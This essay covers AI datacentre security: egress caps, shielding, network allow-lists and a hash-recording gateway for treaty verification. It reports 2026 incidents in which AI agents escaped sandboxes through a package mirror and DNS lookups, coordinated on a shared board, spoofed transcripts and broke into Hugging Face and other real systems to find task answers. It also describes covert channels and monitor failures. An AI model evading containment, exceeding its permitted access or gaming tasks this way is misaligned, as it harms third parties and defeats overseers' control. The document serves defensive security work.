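Ordinary network equipment is too fast for the one-year caps. The slowest standard Ethernet port runs at 10 Mbit/s, which would let 1 TB out in nine days. The company would need a purpose-built limiter or a slow serial line. If several enclaves hold the same weights, it would also have to divide the cap among them, in case a thief gets into all of them.

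A cap of 0.25 Mbit/s lets out 2.7 GB a day. Rinberg and his co-authors roughly estimated that a team of twenty produces 5 GB of egress a week through its use of AI models. At that rate, the cap is enough for about 80 people, and the cap for a 6 TB model is enough for about 460.

Automated research could need much more. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 17 MB of text a day, so the lower cap would allow about 160 agents. If nine tenths of their writing is reasoning that stays inside the enclave, the cap would allow 1,600. Compressing the rest to 1.4 bits per token, as in Rinberg's tests, would raise this to more than 35,000. In theory, the cap is therefore compatible with automated research, but only if the enclave removes most of what the agents write and compresses the rest.

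A company with very many agents, or with a small but capable model, might still send out too much data for a cap to protect the weights. It would need the other controls that Thiergart and colleagues call for in such cases.

The cap also does not stop research ideas from leaking, though the draft counts them among the assets to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some can be shared in a brief conversation or read off a screen. To protect these, the company has to rely on the air gap, the closed rooms and staff vetting.

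### Testing the limit and blocking other exits

NIST's version of the control requires regular exfiltration tests, and the draft lets the company decide how often to run them. If staff try to send out a dummy file for an hour under a cap of 0.25 Mbit/s, no more than about 114 MB should get through. RAND recommends both automated and manual exfiltration attempts as early as Level 4, along with ongoing research into new ways to attack the interfaces to the weights.

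Testing only the main connection would miss other routes. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based on input from 21 security experts, lists three ways to get weights out: the main network, covert channels, and the management network. Operators use the management network to control and repair servers when the main network is down. The management network needs a limit as strict as the main network's, and testers have to try to get weights out through it too.

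Certification is another weak point. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager handles accreditation, whereas the government accredits secure rooms in the US intelligence system. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance, but don't have an answer yet.

Radio can bypass every limit on the cables, so the draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the protected rooms and requires radio shielding around those rooms. Computers also emit weak signals that reveal something about the data they are processing, and their power use varies with their workload. The rules against such leaks, known as TEMPEST, require equipment that conditions the power supply so that nobody can read the computers' activity from the power lines.

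Racks that process protected models need a second shield that weakens signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. The draft justifies this partly by the possibility that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary a computer's emissions to send messages. It is still undecided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

Stray emissions would probably leak data far too slowly for someone to steal weights, but at 100 bit/s they could leak a 256-bit encryption key in less than three seconds. A spy who had copied one of the encrypted drives that carry weights between buildings would need only its key to read them. One way to reduce this risk is to keep the key inside the receiving chips, which under the draft have protected key storage that the server can't read.

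### Copying, training and research under the cap

A company that wants to run its model in ten buildings has to bring the weights to each one. The egress cap is designed so that sending them out of the first enclave over the network would take a year. Writing 6 TB to a hard disk at 250 MB a second takes about seven hours, and reading it at the other end takes another seven. With travel, a copy might take a day or two. The two-person rule for critical operations adds staff time. If the company updated its model weekly, it would send out 520 drives a year.

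Training one model across several buildings is much harder. Each site trains on part of the data, and the sites regularly exchange their changes to the weights so that they all continue with the same model. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters at two bytes each, a full set of changes is 3.2 TB, which would take more than three years to send at 0.25 Mbit/s. To send a set every day, the company would have to shrink it by a factor of about 1,200.

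Drives could carry a full set every day. Ten disks working in parallel take about 20 minutes to write 3.2 TB and another 20 to read it. But a 60-day training run would then have only 60 exchanges, whereas ordinary training has one after every step, or many thousands in a run. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning, for example, might work with one exchange a day. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and each site can generate and score many attempts by itself. They accept that the rule may make training across several sites infeasible.

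They also leave open whether a long-distance link could ever be safe enough to replace the drives, even with several encryption devices in a row. Until someone answers that, a company planning for SL5 would do best to put all the chips for a training run in one building.

Some work, such as interpretability research, has to stay inside the enclave because it produces too much data to export. For a model with 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, a record of the internal activity would take up 2 MB per token. The daily allowance of 2.7 GB would cover about 1,400 tokens, or two to three pages of text. Researchers therefore have to send their analysis programs in and get only the findings back. Each new program needs testing and a signature first, which could be a serious obstacle for people used to changing their code many times a day.

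Repairs will also be slower, because RAND's measures for SL5 put security ahead of keeping the system running. Staff are not allowed to plug in an outside device, even to diagnose a critical fault. RAND also found that measures that reduce productivity were the most controversial among its experts.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a less flexible data center that avoids many of these problems. It only runs finished models, so it needs no training traffic or research access. Its software is fixed, data diodes separate its parts, and mathematical proofs back up the most critical components. RAND now believes companies could build such a center with proven technology, but it recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step. It recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connections, fixed software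 and restricted access would make them impractical for most other uses.

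## AI agents that reached the internet from test and training clusters in 2026

An agent on one of the SL5 draft's confined experiment machines can't leak a protected model, but if it reaches the internet, it can break into other people's computers. Agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing did so in 2026, and an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send messages out. These incidents test controls on where traffic may go, a factor the leak-time formula does not include.

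### Allow-lists, proxies and name lookup

The strictest ordinary firewall setting is default deny, which blocks every outgoing connection unless its destination is on a list of permitted addresses, called an allow-list. Blocking only known bad addresses is more convenient, but it doesn't stop connections to bad addresses that nobody has listed.

Many websites share numerical addresses or change them often, so owners usually add a proxy that every web request must pass through. The proxy can refuse any site whose name isn't on the list. If it also decrypts the traffic, it can allow reading a page but block uploading a file.

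Before a computer can connect to a named site, it has to look up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). It sends the name to a resolver, a server that does these lookups for other machines. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it forwards the query to servers outside the cluster, even if the firewall would block any connection to the site itself. A name can be up to 253 characters long, enough for a short message, and the reply can carry one back. An owner can close this route with a resolver that answers from a fixed local table and forwards nothing.

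An allow-list also doesn't control what a permitted service does next. For example, agents may be allowed to contact a package mirror, an internal server that supplies software packages and is itself allowed to fetch missing ones from the internet. If a flaw lets an agent choose which address the mirror fetches, the agent can reach any site through it, and the firewall won't block the traffic because both connections are permitted. If the allow-list includes a public website that fetches other pages for its visitors, an agent can use it the same way without exploiting a flaw.

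The risk grows with every service on the list. If ten services each have an independent 2 percent chance of offering such a route, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

### OpenAI's package mirror and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, and got their software from an internal package mirror. OpenAI says in its August technical report that its outbound network controls stopped an agent that tried to reach the internet directly on 9 July. The agent then exploited the mirror and reached the internet through it. Other agents had already used the mirror to open a public web page on 8 July.

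The agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks and guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, might host the answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they combined login credentials that users had left exposed online with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox, but many of them could write to the same mirror, and they turned it into a message board. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research scientist to OpenAI for six days, and then produced its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board,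 and 700 took part in the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on accounts belonging to the mirror, and staff linked the activity to the break-in the next day.

They had missed earlier chances. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to agents using the mirror as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, the responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights on the mirror, so they took it offline and brought up a rebuilt version. Agents reached the internet through the new mirror less than two days after it started. The rebuild had fixed the known flaws but left the relay in place, so the agents needed only one more flaw to get through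 again.

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the sandboxes' access to the mirror, and it later removed the mirror from that environment. It also blocked all outbound connections, then began allowing connections to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk work is no longer allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly. It now runs behind two separate layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, so that a mistake in one layer doesn't give it internet access.

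### A name lookup on 20 September

OpenAI's next failure happened during training. An agent was supposed to identify the author of a blog post by searching a stored copy of the web, without live access. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), a Press Trust of India report, when the agent's searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but the web proxy blocked the request. The agent then used the environment's DNS resolver, which could reach the public internet, to pass questions to a chatbot through an outside domain service.

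After getting an answer to a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and in the remaining four it asked for other ways to reach the web.

Detection was much faster than in July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run should have stopped automatically and didn't, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, which was long enough for a malicious agent to do a lot of damage.

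OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It added blocks at two independent layers. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also restricted DNS queries. The company gave up training that particular model, although the model's reward signal had already penalized the behaviour. Frontier training resumed on 1 October.

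### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the July incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations.

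These runs had no network controls. Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment, had left its machines connected to the internet, and because of a misunderstanding, neither company knew. The only restriction was a sentence in the prompt stating that the model had no internet access. That sentence probably made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

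In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Another model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one of them, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

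Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two organizations it was able to contact hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic says that checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped. The check can be as simple as trying to open an outside website from the test machine and confirming that it doesn't load.

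Anthropic promised continuous transcript monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that the incidents led to a temporary halt in training. Other Irregular customers had the same problem. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI post about a misconfigured Irregular test in which an OpenAI model also attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

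### Why an egress cap would have made no difference

The table shows how long some of the traffic in these incidents would have taken to pass through a cap of 0.25 Mbit/s, the rate at which a terabyte of weights takes about a year to transfer. The traffic sizes are estimates that assume each question to the chatbot fitted into one maximum-length lookup and each attempt to contact a scanned target took one 60-byte packet.

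| Outgoing traffic | Size | Time at 0.25 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| One command to a hacked server | 1 kB | 0.03 seconds |
| 18 questions to the chatbot | 4.6 kB | 0.15 seconds |
| A scan of 9,000 targets | 540 kB | 17 seconds |
| Acknowledgements for a 731 MB download | 10 MB | 5 minutes |

The last row refers to a private file that one of OpenAI's agents downloaded through the mirror in July. Nearly all of that traffic was ingress, which an egress cap doesn't limit. The 70,000 messages between agents wouldn't have counted toward the cap either, because the board was on an internal server.

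A lower cap wouldn't solve the problem. An owner would have to set it at about 4 bit/s to keep 4.6 kB of questions inside the cluster for two and a half hours, and the cluster could then do hardly any legitimate work.

The cap would still have protected model weights, because even a resolver that forwarded 1,000 lookups a second, each with a full-length name, would need at least 46 days to leak a terabyte. An owner worried about both theft and misbehaving agents therefore needs both controls.

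Traffic counts can still help with detection if they track the number of servers contacted rather than bytes. A cluster that normally contacts 20 approved servers would stand out as soon as it tried to contact 9,000 new ones. OpenAI's new design includes alerts for unusual volumes on approved connections, but a few short questions to an approved server would probably not trigger them.

### Packages, search and websites without the internet

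Agents learn to write software by installing packages, and learn to do research by searching the web. Disconnecting them from the internet makes some of their tasks impossible, which was one cause of the July incident. In May, OpenAI had given an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files behind links it couldn't open, and the agent tried to get through the mirror instead. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test. These were 22 percent of the tasks, but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks, or supplying the missing files, would have given the agents less reason to look for a way out.

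Leaving the connection open has its own risks. The UK AI Security Institute left it open in one evaluation so that agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. OpenAI says in a post on outside cyber evaluations that its model GPT-5.6 Sol then took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. The testers had told the agents which systems they could attack, but not how they could use the internet.

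A local mirror can supply packages safely if the owner fills it in advance. New packages arrive through a data diode or a staging area, and the mirror has no outgoing connection. An agent that takes over such a mirror gains no route to the internet. It might still leave notes there for other agents, so the owner should also make the mirror read-only. The drawback is that agents have to wait for staff to add any package the owner didn't foresee.

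Recorded copies of websites can replace much of the live web. Every page has to come from storage, because a cache that fetches missing pages is a proxy. OpenAI's earlier web cache could pass on live requests, and in May agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face and run their own relay there. A recorded copy can also contain material the owner would rather leave out. The agent in the September incident guessed which benchmark its task came from and found the benchmark's questions and scoring script in the offline copy.

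Saved copies of web pages also go out of date, and they can't process a form that an agent fills in. Simulated sites can solve part of this problem, but somebody has to build them.

For tasks that need a live website, the owner can run the browser on a separate machine that holds no weights or passwords. The agent sends it a narrow request, such as a search term, and gets back text. A hostile website can then take over only the browser machine. This setup protects the cluster more than everyone else, because the search term can still carry a message and the browser can still send a harmful request. The browser machine therefore needs its own allow-list and a proxy that permits only reading.

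OpenAI said in a post of 18 August that its stricter research environments have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that physically separating data centers from the internet would be worth it for a company acting alone. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), he argued that research teams would have to move to where the data centers are, such as Iowa. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote that the training environments are hard to secure because thousands of researchers build and change them.

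OpenAI nevertheless announced on 23 October that it had removed live internet access from the training of all its frontier models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents keep their browsers and coding tools but use them on stored content. Using an offline copy of the web is less drastic than the step Adler had in mind, because mainly the models lose live access. OpenAI now considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluations. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access two weeks earlier, according to InfoCom.

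The change doesn't extend to finished products, because an agent that books a trip for a customer has to use real websites. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own behaviour and the surrounding system's controls in finished products.

### What OpenAI asks of containment

OpenAI set out its standards for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. OpenAI wants such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full safety cases an aspiration because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft.

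Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, research infrastructure and outer perimeter, using checkpoints from the training runs themselves. They should also attack every service the model could touch, including the internet cache. In July, such attacks might have exposed the mirror as a way out. The tests have to continue throughout training, since a later checkpoint may find a flaw that an earlier one missed.

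The guidelines also call for live monitoring that alerts a person and automatically pauses the run before it can do harm, a step that failed on 20 September. Transcripts of agents' actions should go into storage that nobody can overwrite. One reason is that 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined in its investigation were spoofed, according to noze. OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

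OpenAI assigned teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its research environments and has published some of the results. Its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or that would set off an alarm, and OpenAI's full account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, has a section on novel paths to the internet.

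The agents also escaped from virtual machines, the software-based computers meant to isolate them from the physical ones. Some communicated by changing the contents of a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load, a covert channel much like the ones Lampson described in 1973. This channel doesn't lead out of the cluster, but it could let supposedly isolated agents coordinate as they did in July. OpenAI says it has reported and fixed flaws in several virtual machine programs, and that its monitors now look for agents' attempts to collaborate.

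OpenAI also replayed the July activity with its new monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar attack, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring after studying this one.

By 18 November, OpenAI had concluded that sandboxes alone can't contain highly capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes network and cloud perimeters that cut the whole training cluster off from the internet, in addition to the sandboxes and virtual machines inside it. OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

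## A gateway that records all traffic for an outside verifier

OpenAI reconstructed its July incident largely from its own records, which it had good reason to want accurate. A state that secretly breaks an agreement on AI may benefit from inaccurate records, so an outside Verifier needs a traffic record that the Prover (the state being checked) can't alter and that doesn't reveal the Prover's secrets.

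Recording traffic at the boundary helps with some of the tasks that Baker and colleagues set for the Verifier, mainly confirming that declared work ran as claimed and that nothing else ran in the known data centers. It can't reveal secret data centers. They treat network taps as one of six layers of evidence, alongside others such as power sensors and whistleblower programs. Owners could add taps to chips already in use, whereas relying on security features inside the chips might mean replacing insecure chips.

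Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can yet verify rules on what a data center computes, but that a few years of serious effort would probably make it possible. One scheme in their report combines narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in each data center with a mutually verified data center that can analyse confidential records. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a device that could serve as one of the report's "digital perimeters", which fix a record of a cluster's traffic.

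### Hashes instead of copies

The Secure Gateway Device, or SeGaDev, gives the Verifier hashes of the traffic instead of copies. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short number, here 256 bits. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data, and changing even one bit produces a completely different hash. The Prover keeps the data, and the Verifier can later ask to check the data behind any hash. If the Prover has altered it, the hashes won't match.

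Every link between the chips and the outside world has to run through such a gateway. Cankaya and colleagues would put it just inside the point where the data center decrypts traffic from the internet, so that it handles readable data. A large site would probably need many gateways, perhaps one per pod. If the data center also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway can hash the encrypted data while the Prover stores the keys. The Prover could then hide a message in its choice of keys, so the Prover and the Verifier might have to generate them together.

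### A packet's way through the gateway

A packet consists of a payload, such as a piece of a model's answer, and headers with addresses and other delivery information. An outgoing packet goes through these steps:

1. An active warden, a device that rewrites traffic as it passes, overwrites the header fields that the sender could choose freely. It takes the new values from a stock of random numbers that both sides have generated together, and sets unused padding to zero.
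2. The warden holds the packet in a buffer and sends it on at a fixed time, so that the gaps between packets can't carry a message. Because the warden sends out new light, it also removes any signal hidden in the light itself, for example in its polarization.
3. A hash processor computes one hash for the payloads of a group of packets.
4. The hash leaves on a separate fibre. The Prover and the Verifier each receive a copy and note the time. The gateway doesn't send a timestamp, because the last digits of a precise time could hide data.

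Incoming packets get the same treatment in the opposite direction.

The headers need rewriting because fields such as the port number can carry hidden data. A computer that opens a connection picks a port number for its own end, and the choice between 5000 and 5001 can carry one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, this adds up to about 10 MB a day. A server inside the data center typically has about 28,000 ports to choose from, so it can send almost 15 bits with each connection it opens.

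The warden has to store every replacement so that replies still reach the right program. For TCP connections, it also has to adjust the sequence numbers of every packet in both directions, which takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection. Replacing the fields according to a fixed public rule would be easier to check, but outsiders could then predict the numbers and hijack connections.

### Coin flips and split light

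If one side supplied the random numbers, it could hide messages in them. The gateway therefore uses a coin-flip protocol. Each side picks a string of bits and commits to it, for example by sending its hash. Only then do both reveal their strings, and each checks the other's string against the commitment. They combine the two by writing a 1 wherever the bits differ and a 0 wherever they agree:

0110 combined with 1100 gives 1010

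The result is random as long as at least one side chose its bits at random. Neither side can control the result, because each had to commit to its bits before seeing the other's. The two sides prepare many of these values in advance so that packets aren't delayed, and use them in a fixed order so that both can work out which value belongs in which field.

Each side needs to see the warden's output to check that the warden used the right values. A passive optical splitter can send the output to both. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light goes down each. It contains no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, keep either side from sending anything back into the other's line.

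The same method protects the Prover on the fibre that carries the hashes. The Verifier relies on the hash processor, so the Prover has to assume that the processor might send out secrets. The Prover receives a copy of everything the processor sends, recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic, and would detect any extra bit. To stop the processor from signalling through timing or brightness, the Prover puts its own re-timing device on the fibre. This device might alter the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the device's output back to the Verifier's processor for comparison.

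Each side therefore has to trust only its own processors and some glass. This matters because there is no accepted method for proving that a complex chip contains no backdoor. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft on the wider system, Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. He writes that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. *If you can't trust then verify* explains that each side would worry that the other's spy agency had tampered with a shared design, but might feel safe enough with chips from its own country.

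Hashes can still reveal data that is short enough to guess. If each hash covered a packet with a single token, and the rest of the packet was predictable, the Verifier could hash the packet with every token in a 200,000-token vocabulary and find the match. Longer sequences take more guesses. A chip as fast as the best Bitcoin-mining hardware could try 5 × 10²⁰ sequences in a month, which is enough to guess up to six tokens if each token has about 1,000 plausible successors. Hashing 100 packets together makes the sequence too long to guess.

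### Challenging the records

The Verifier can challenge a record at any time by naming its hash. Because the data must not leave the Prover's site, the check happens there in a small auditing cluster with no other connections. Cankaya recommends at least three computers with different hardware and software, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. The challenge enters through a data diode. Each computer confirms that the Prover's data matches the hash, reruns the declared model on the recorded input, and tests the result against the rules of the agreement. The verdict leaves the cluster only if the computers agree, and it can be as short as the hash of the offending data.

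Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which neither side may fully trust. The trusted computer can still use such a chip by giving it the recorded input but withholding the output that the Prover claimed. A compromised chip then has no answer to copy, so it has to do the calculation to produce a matching output.

The chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

where *p* is the share of false records and *k* is the number of randomly chosen challenges. With 3,200 challenges, a Verifier detects misreporting of 0.1 percent with a probability of 96 percent. The same number works for a cluster of any size.

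The method suits long-running violations. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs (AI chips), 0.1 percent corresponds to 200 GPUs running something undeclared around the clock. A one-off leak is much harder to find. If only one of a billion records is false, 3,200 challenges have about a three-in-a-million chance of including it.

A software bug or a damaged file can also cause a mismatch. If one honest record in 1,000 failed the check this way, 3,200 challenges would produce about three false alarms. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate, but hasn't worked out the procedure. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Cankaya's draft couldn't see what anyone would build to solve this problem.

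If the auditing cluster is too hard to secure, mathematical proofs of correct computation could eventually replace it. These proofs are slow, but sampling keeps the number needed manageable. Cankaya cites a system that needs 803 seconds on one older A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, 3,200 proofs would take one chip about 30 days, or 30 chips about one day. Frontier models are much larger, and such proofs don't yet reproduce the rounding in the original calculation.

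The Prover also has to keep the data for as long as the agreement requires. For 100,000 GPUs that each write 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a year's output at 1.26 million TB, assuming each token is sent with 200 bytes of streaming overhead. This would fill 45,000 hard disks costing about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cluster's cost. Storing the text without the overhead would reduce the output to about 25,000 TB, and the prompts would then take up most of the space.

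### What the gateway still lets out

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much data the Prover could covertly send through a working gateway. With a 10-millisecond buffer, up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes fit into each release on a 100 Gbit/s link. The Prover can convey about 19 bits per release, or 1.9 kbit/s, by choosing how many packets to send.

The order of the packets can carry far more information, since the Prover controls all the outgoing connections. If 1,000 connections each contribute one packet to every release, their order can convey about 8,500 bits per release, or 850 kbit/s. The warden can prevent this by sending a fixed number of packets for each connection, in a fixed order, in every release. Quiet connections would then presumably need filler packets, which use up bandwidth. The Prover could still signal by opening and closing connections at chosen moments, but at a much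 lower rate.

It could also fake hardware failures. Meta's Llama 3 training had about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, so a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could plausibly report 96 a day. If an answer can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point where a failure cuts it off can convey about 13 bits, or about 1 kbit a day in total. This estimate may be too low, because a server generates answers for many users at once and one crash can interrupt them all. But even with 1,000 interrupted answers per crash, the channel would carry only about 14 bit/s.

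The model's own output is by far the largest channel. Cankaya and colleagues use a figure of 0.1 bits per token for what a sender can hide from replay, and assume a cluster working at full capacity:

0.1 bits × 200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens per second = 40 Mbit/s

At this rate, a terabyte would leave in under three days. The Prover might get data out faster by sending itself suitable prompts. Kezins found rates of 0.14 to 0.27 bits per token for this situation, at which a terabyte would leave in 21 to 40 hours.

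| Channel | Capacity | 1 TB | 10 kB secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output under replay | 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days | 0.002 seconds |
| Order of packets on 1,000 connections, before the fix | 850 kbit/s | 109 days | 0.09 seconds |
| Number of packets per release, before the fix | 1.9 kbit/s | 130 years | 42 seconds |
| Faked failures, one answer each | about 1 kbit per day | about 20 million years | about 2 months |

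The Prover is more likely to smuggle out an undeclared model's answers than its weights. At 16 bits per token, 40 Mbit/s could carry 2.5 million tokens a second, the output of 1,250 GPUs at the assumed 2,000 tokens a second each. Compressing the text would allow several times more. The Verifier therefore can't use the gateway to rule out a substantial hidden service until replay becomes more exact.

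*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that verification can become exact without slowing the Prover's servers. The Prover would record what determines the rounding, including the chip type, the software versions and how the servers divide up the work, instead of forcing every server to round numbers in the same way. According to Cankaya, only the batch size changes while a model is running, and recording it takes a single number. The auditing cluster could then reproduce the original rounding in software, even on different chips. He has demonstrated this for a 4-billion-parameter model, but hasn't made the program efficient.

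Some outgoing data can't be recomputed. A temperature reading, for example, depends on the state of the machine at that moment, and its last digits could hide a message. The agreement therefore has to limit how much of this data may leave. Checking compliance is easy because the gateway has hashed this data along with everything else.

### What exists so far

The gateway is still a design. Its only test was a Python simulation that handled about 39 Mbit/s, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 Gbit/s, roughly 2,600 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The first setup could be one inference server, one gateway and one verification server.

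Most of the gateway's parts have precedents. Researchers at Rice University turned a programmable network switch into an active warden that removes covert channels at 100 Gbit/s. Germany's main stock exchange uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic, partly because financial regulators require reliable records. Hashing is also fast enough, since a programmable chip that costs about $4,000 could hash 410 Gbit/s, more than the 320 Gbit/s that leaves the 100,000-GPU cluster in the storage estimate.

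However, the owners of these devices trust them. Nobody has yet shown that the version with cross-checks works between two hostile parties. A treaty would probably also require a warden with its logic wired into a chip, since a reprogrammable switch gives attackers more to exploit. Nobody has built such a warden. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, is testing whether passive splitters work on the fastest data center links under realistic conditions.

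It is also unclear what else crosses the boundary of a real data center. Engineers' remote sessions, file transfers and work for other tenants pass through the same links, and the Prover has to explain that traffic too. Cankaya's cost estimate assumes that total traffic is at most a hundred times the traffic from serving customers.

Transfers between sites are another problem because the Verifier can't see what happens to data after it leaves. A commenter on Cankaya's draft suggested that training across several data centers might still be possible if every hash that leaves one monitored site matches a hash that enters another. Both gateways would then have to group packets the same way.

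### Messages coming in

The gateway removes covert signals from the headers and timing of incoming packets, but the design does not limit hidden messages in the payloads. Users can write anything in a prompt and attach any file. For example, changing the lowest bit of each colour value in a photo makes no visible difference. An uncompressed photo with a million pixels has three million of these values, so it can hide 375 kB. At 100 photos a second, the Prover could bring in a terabyte of undeclared weights in about seven and a half hours. The gateway would record all the photos, but the auditors might see nothing unusual in them.

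This matters most when a hidden job needs a lot of input and produces a very small result. An undeclared model could search a million smuggled messages for one that mentions a certain plan and identify it with a 20-bit number. Even the 1 kbit a day that faked failures can leak could carry about 60 such results. Cankaya and colleagues suggest a device that rewrites prompts and media files without changing their meaning, but they warn that it might make the service worse and leave it for later work.

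The Verifier can instead look for the hidden job itself, because it uses computing time and electricity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a check that uses a probe clamped to a GPU's power supply. Earlier researchers trained software on examples of different workloads, and one program distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on unfamiliar types of model. But such software may miss tricks that its designers didn't think of. The power-supply check learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. It still needs reliable recordings of honest work for comparison, and a dishonest Prover would have a reason to distort them.

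### Filling memory to show that nothing else is there

An undeclared model must also be stored somewhere between jobs. The Verifier can clear the cluster by filling its memory with random numbers and then checking that they are there. Because random numbers can't be compressed, the Prover can't store them and anything else of significant size. This procedure requires a huge amount of ingress and hardly any egress.

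If a rack has 13.5 TB of memory, filling it takes

13.5 × 10¹² bytes × 8 / 100 Gbit/s = 1,080 seconds

or 18 minutes. At 1 Gbit/s, it takes 30 hours. In the simplest version, the Verifier then sends a new random number and asks for a single hash of this number together with everything in memory. The reply is 32 bytes long, and the Prover can't prepare it in advance. But hashing that much data takes time, which a cheating Prover could use to fetch missing parts from another machine.

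samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a post about Amodo Design's first experiments, describes a stricter check. The Verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and sets a deadline too short for the Prover to get them from elsewhere. A thousand replies of 32 bytes come to 32 kB, which would pass an egress cap of 0.25 Mbit/s in about a second. If 1 percent of the memory held something else, the chance of missing it would be about 0.004 percent.

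The Verifier has to fill all the connected machines at once, including their disks. Otherwise, the Prover could move a hidden model from one machine to another during the check. The Amodo post puts the total for a rack at 500 TB, which would take nearly three hours to send over a 400 Gbit/s link.

Amodo avoids the transfer by having the cluster calculate the fill from a short random key. If this calculation were easy, the Prover could delete the results and recalculate them when asked. Amodo therefore makes each value depend on a long chain of earlier ones. In its tests, recalculating a value in ordinary memory would take at least 65,536 hashes, while the processor could compute only about 40,900 in the millisecond allowed.

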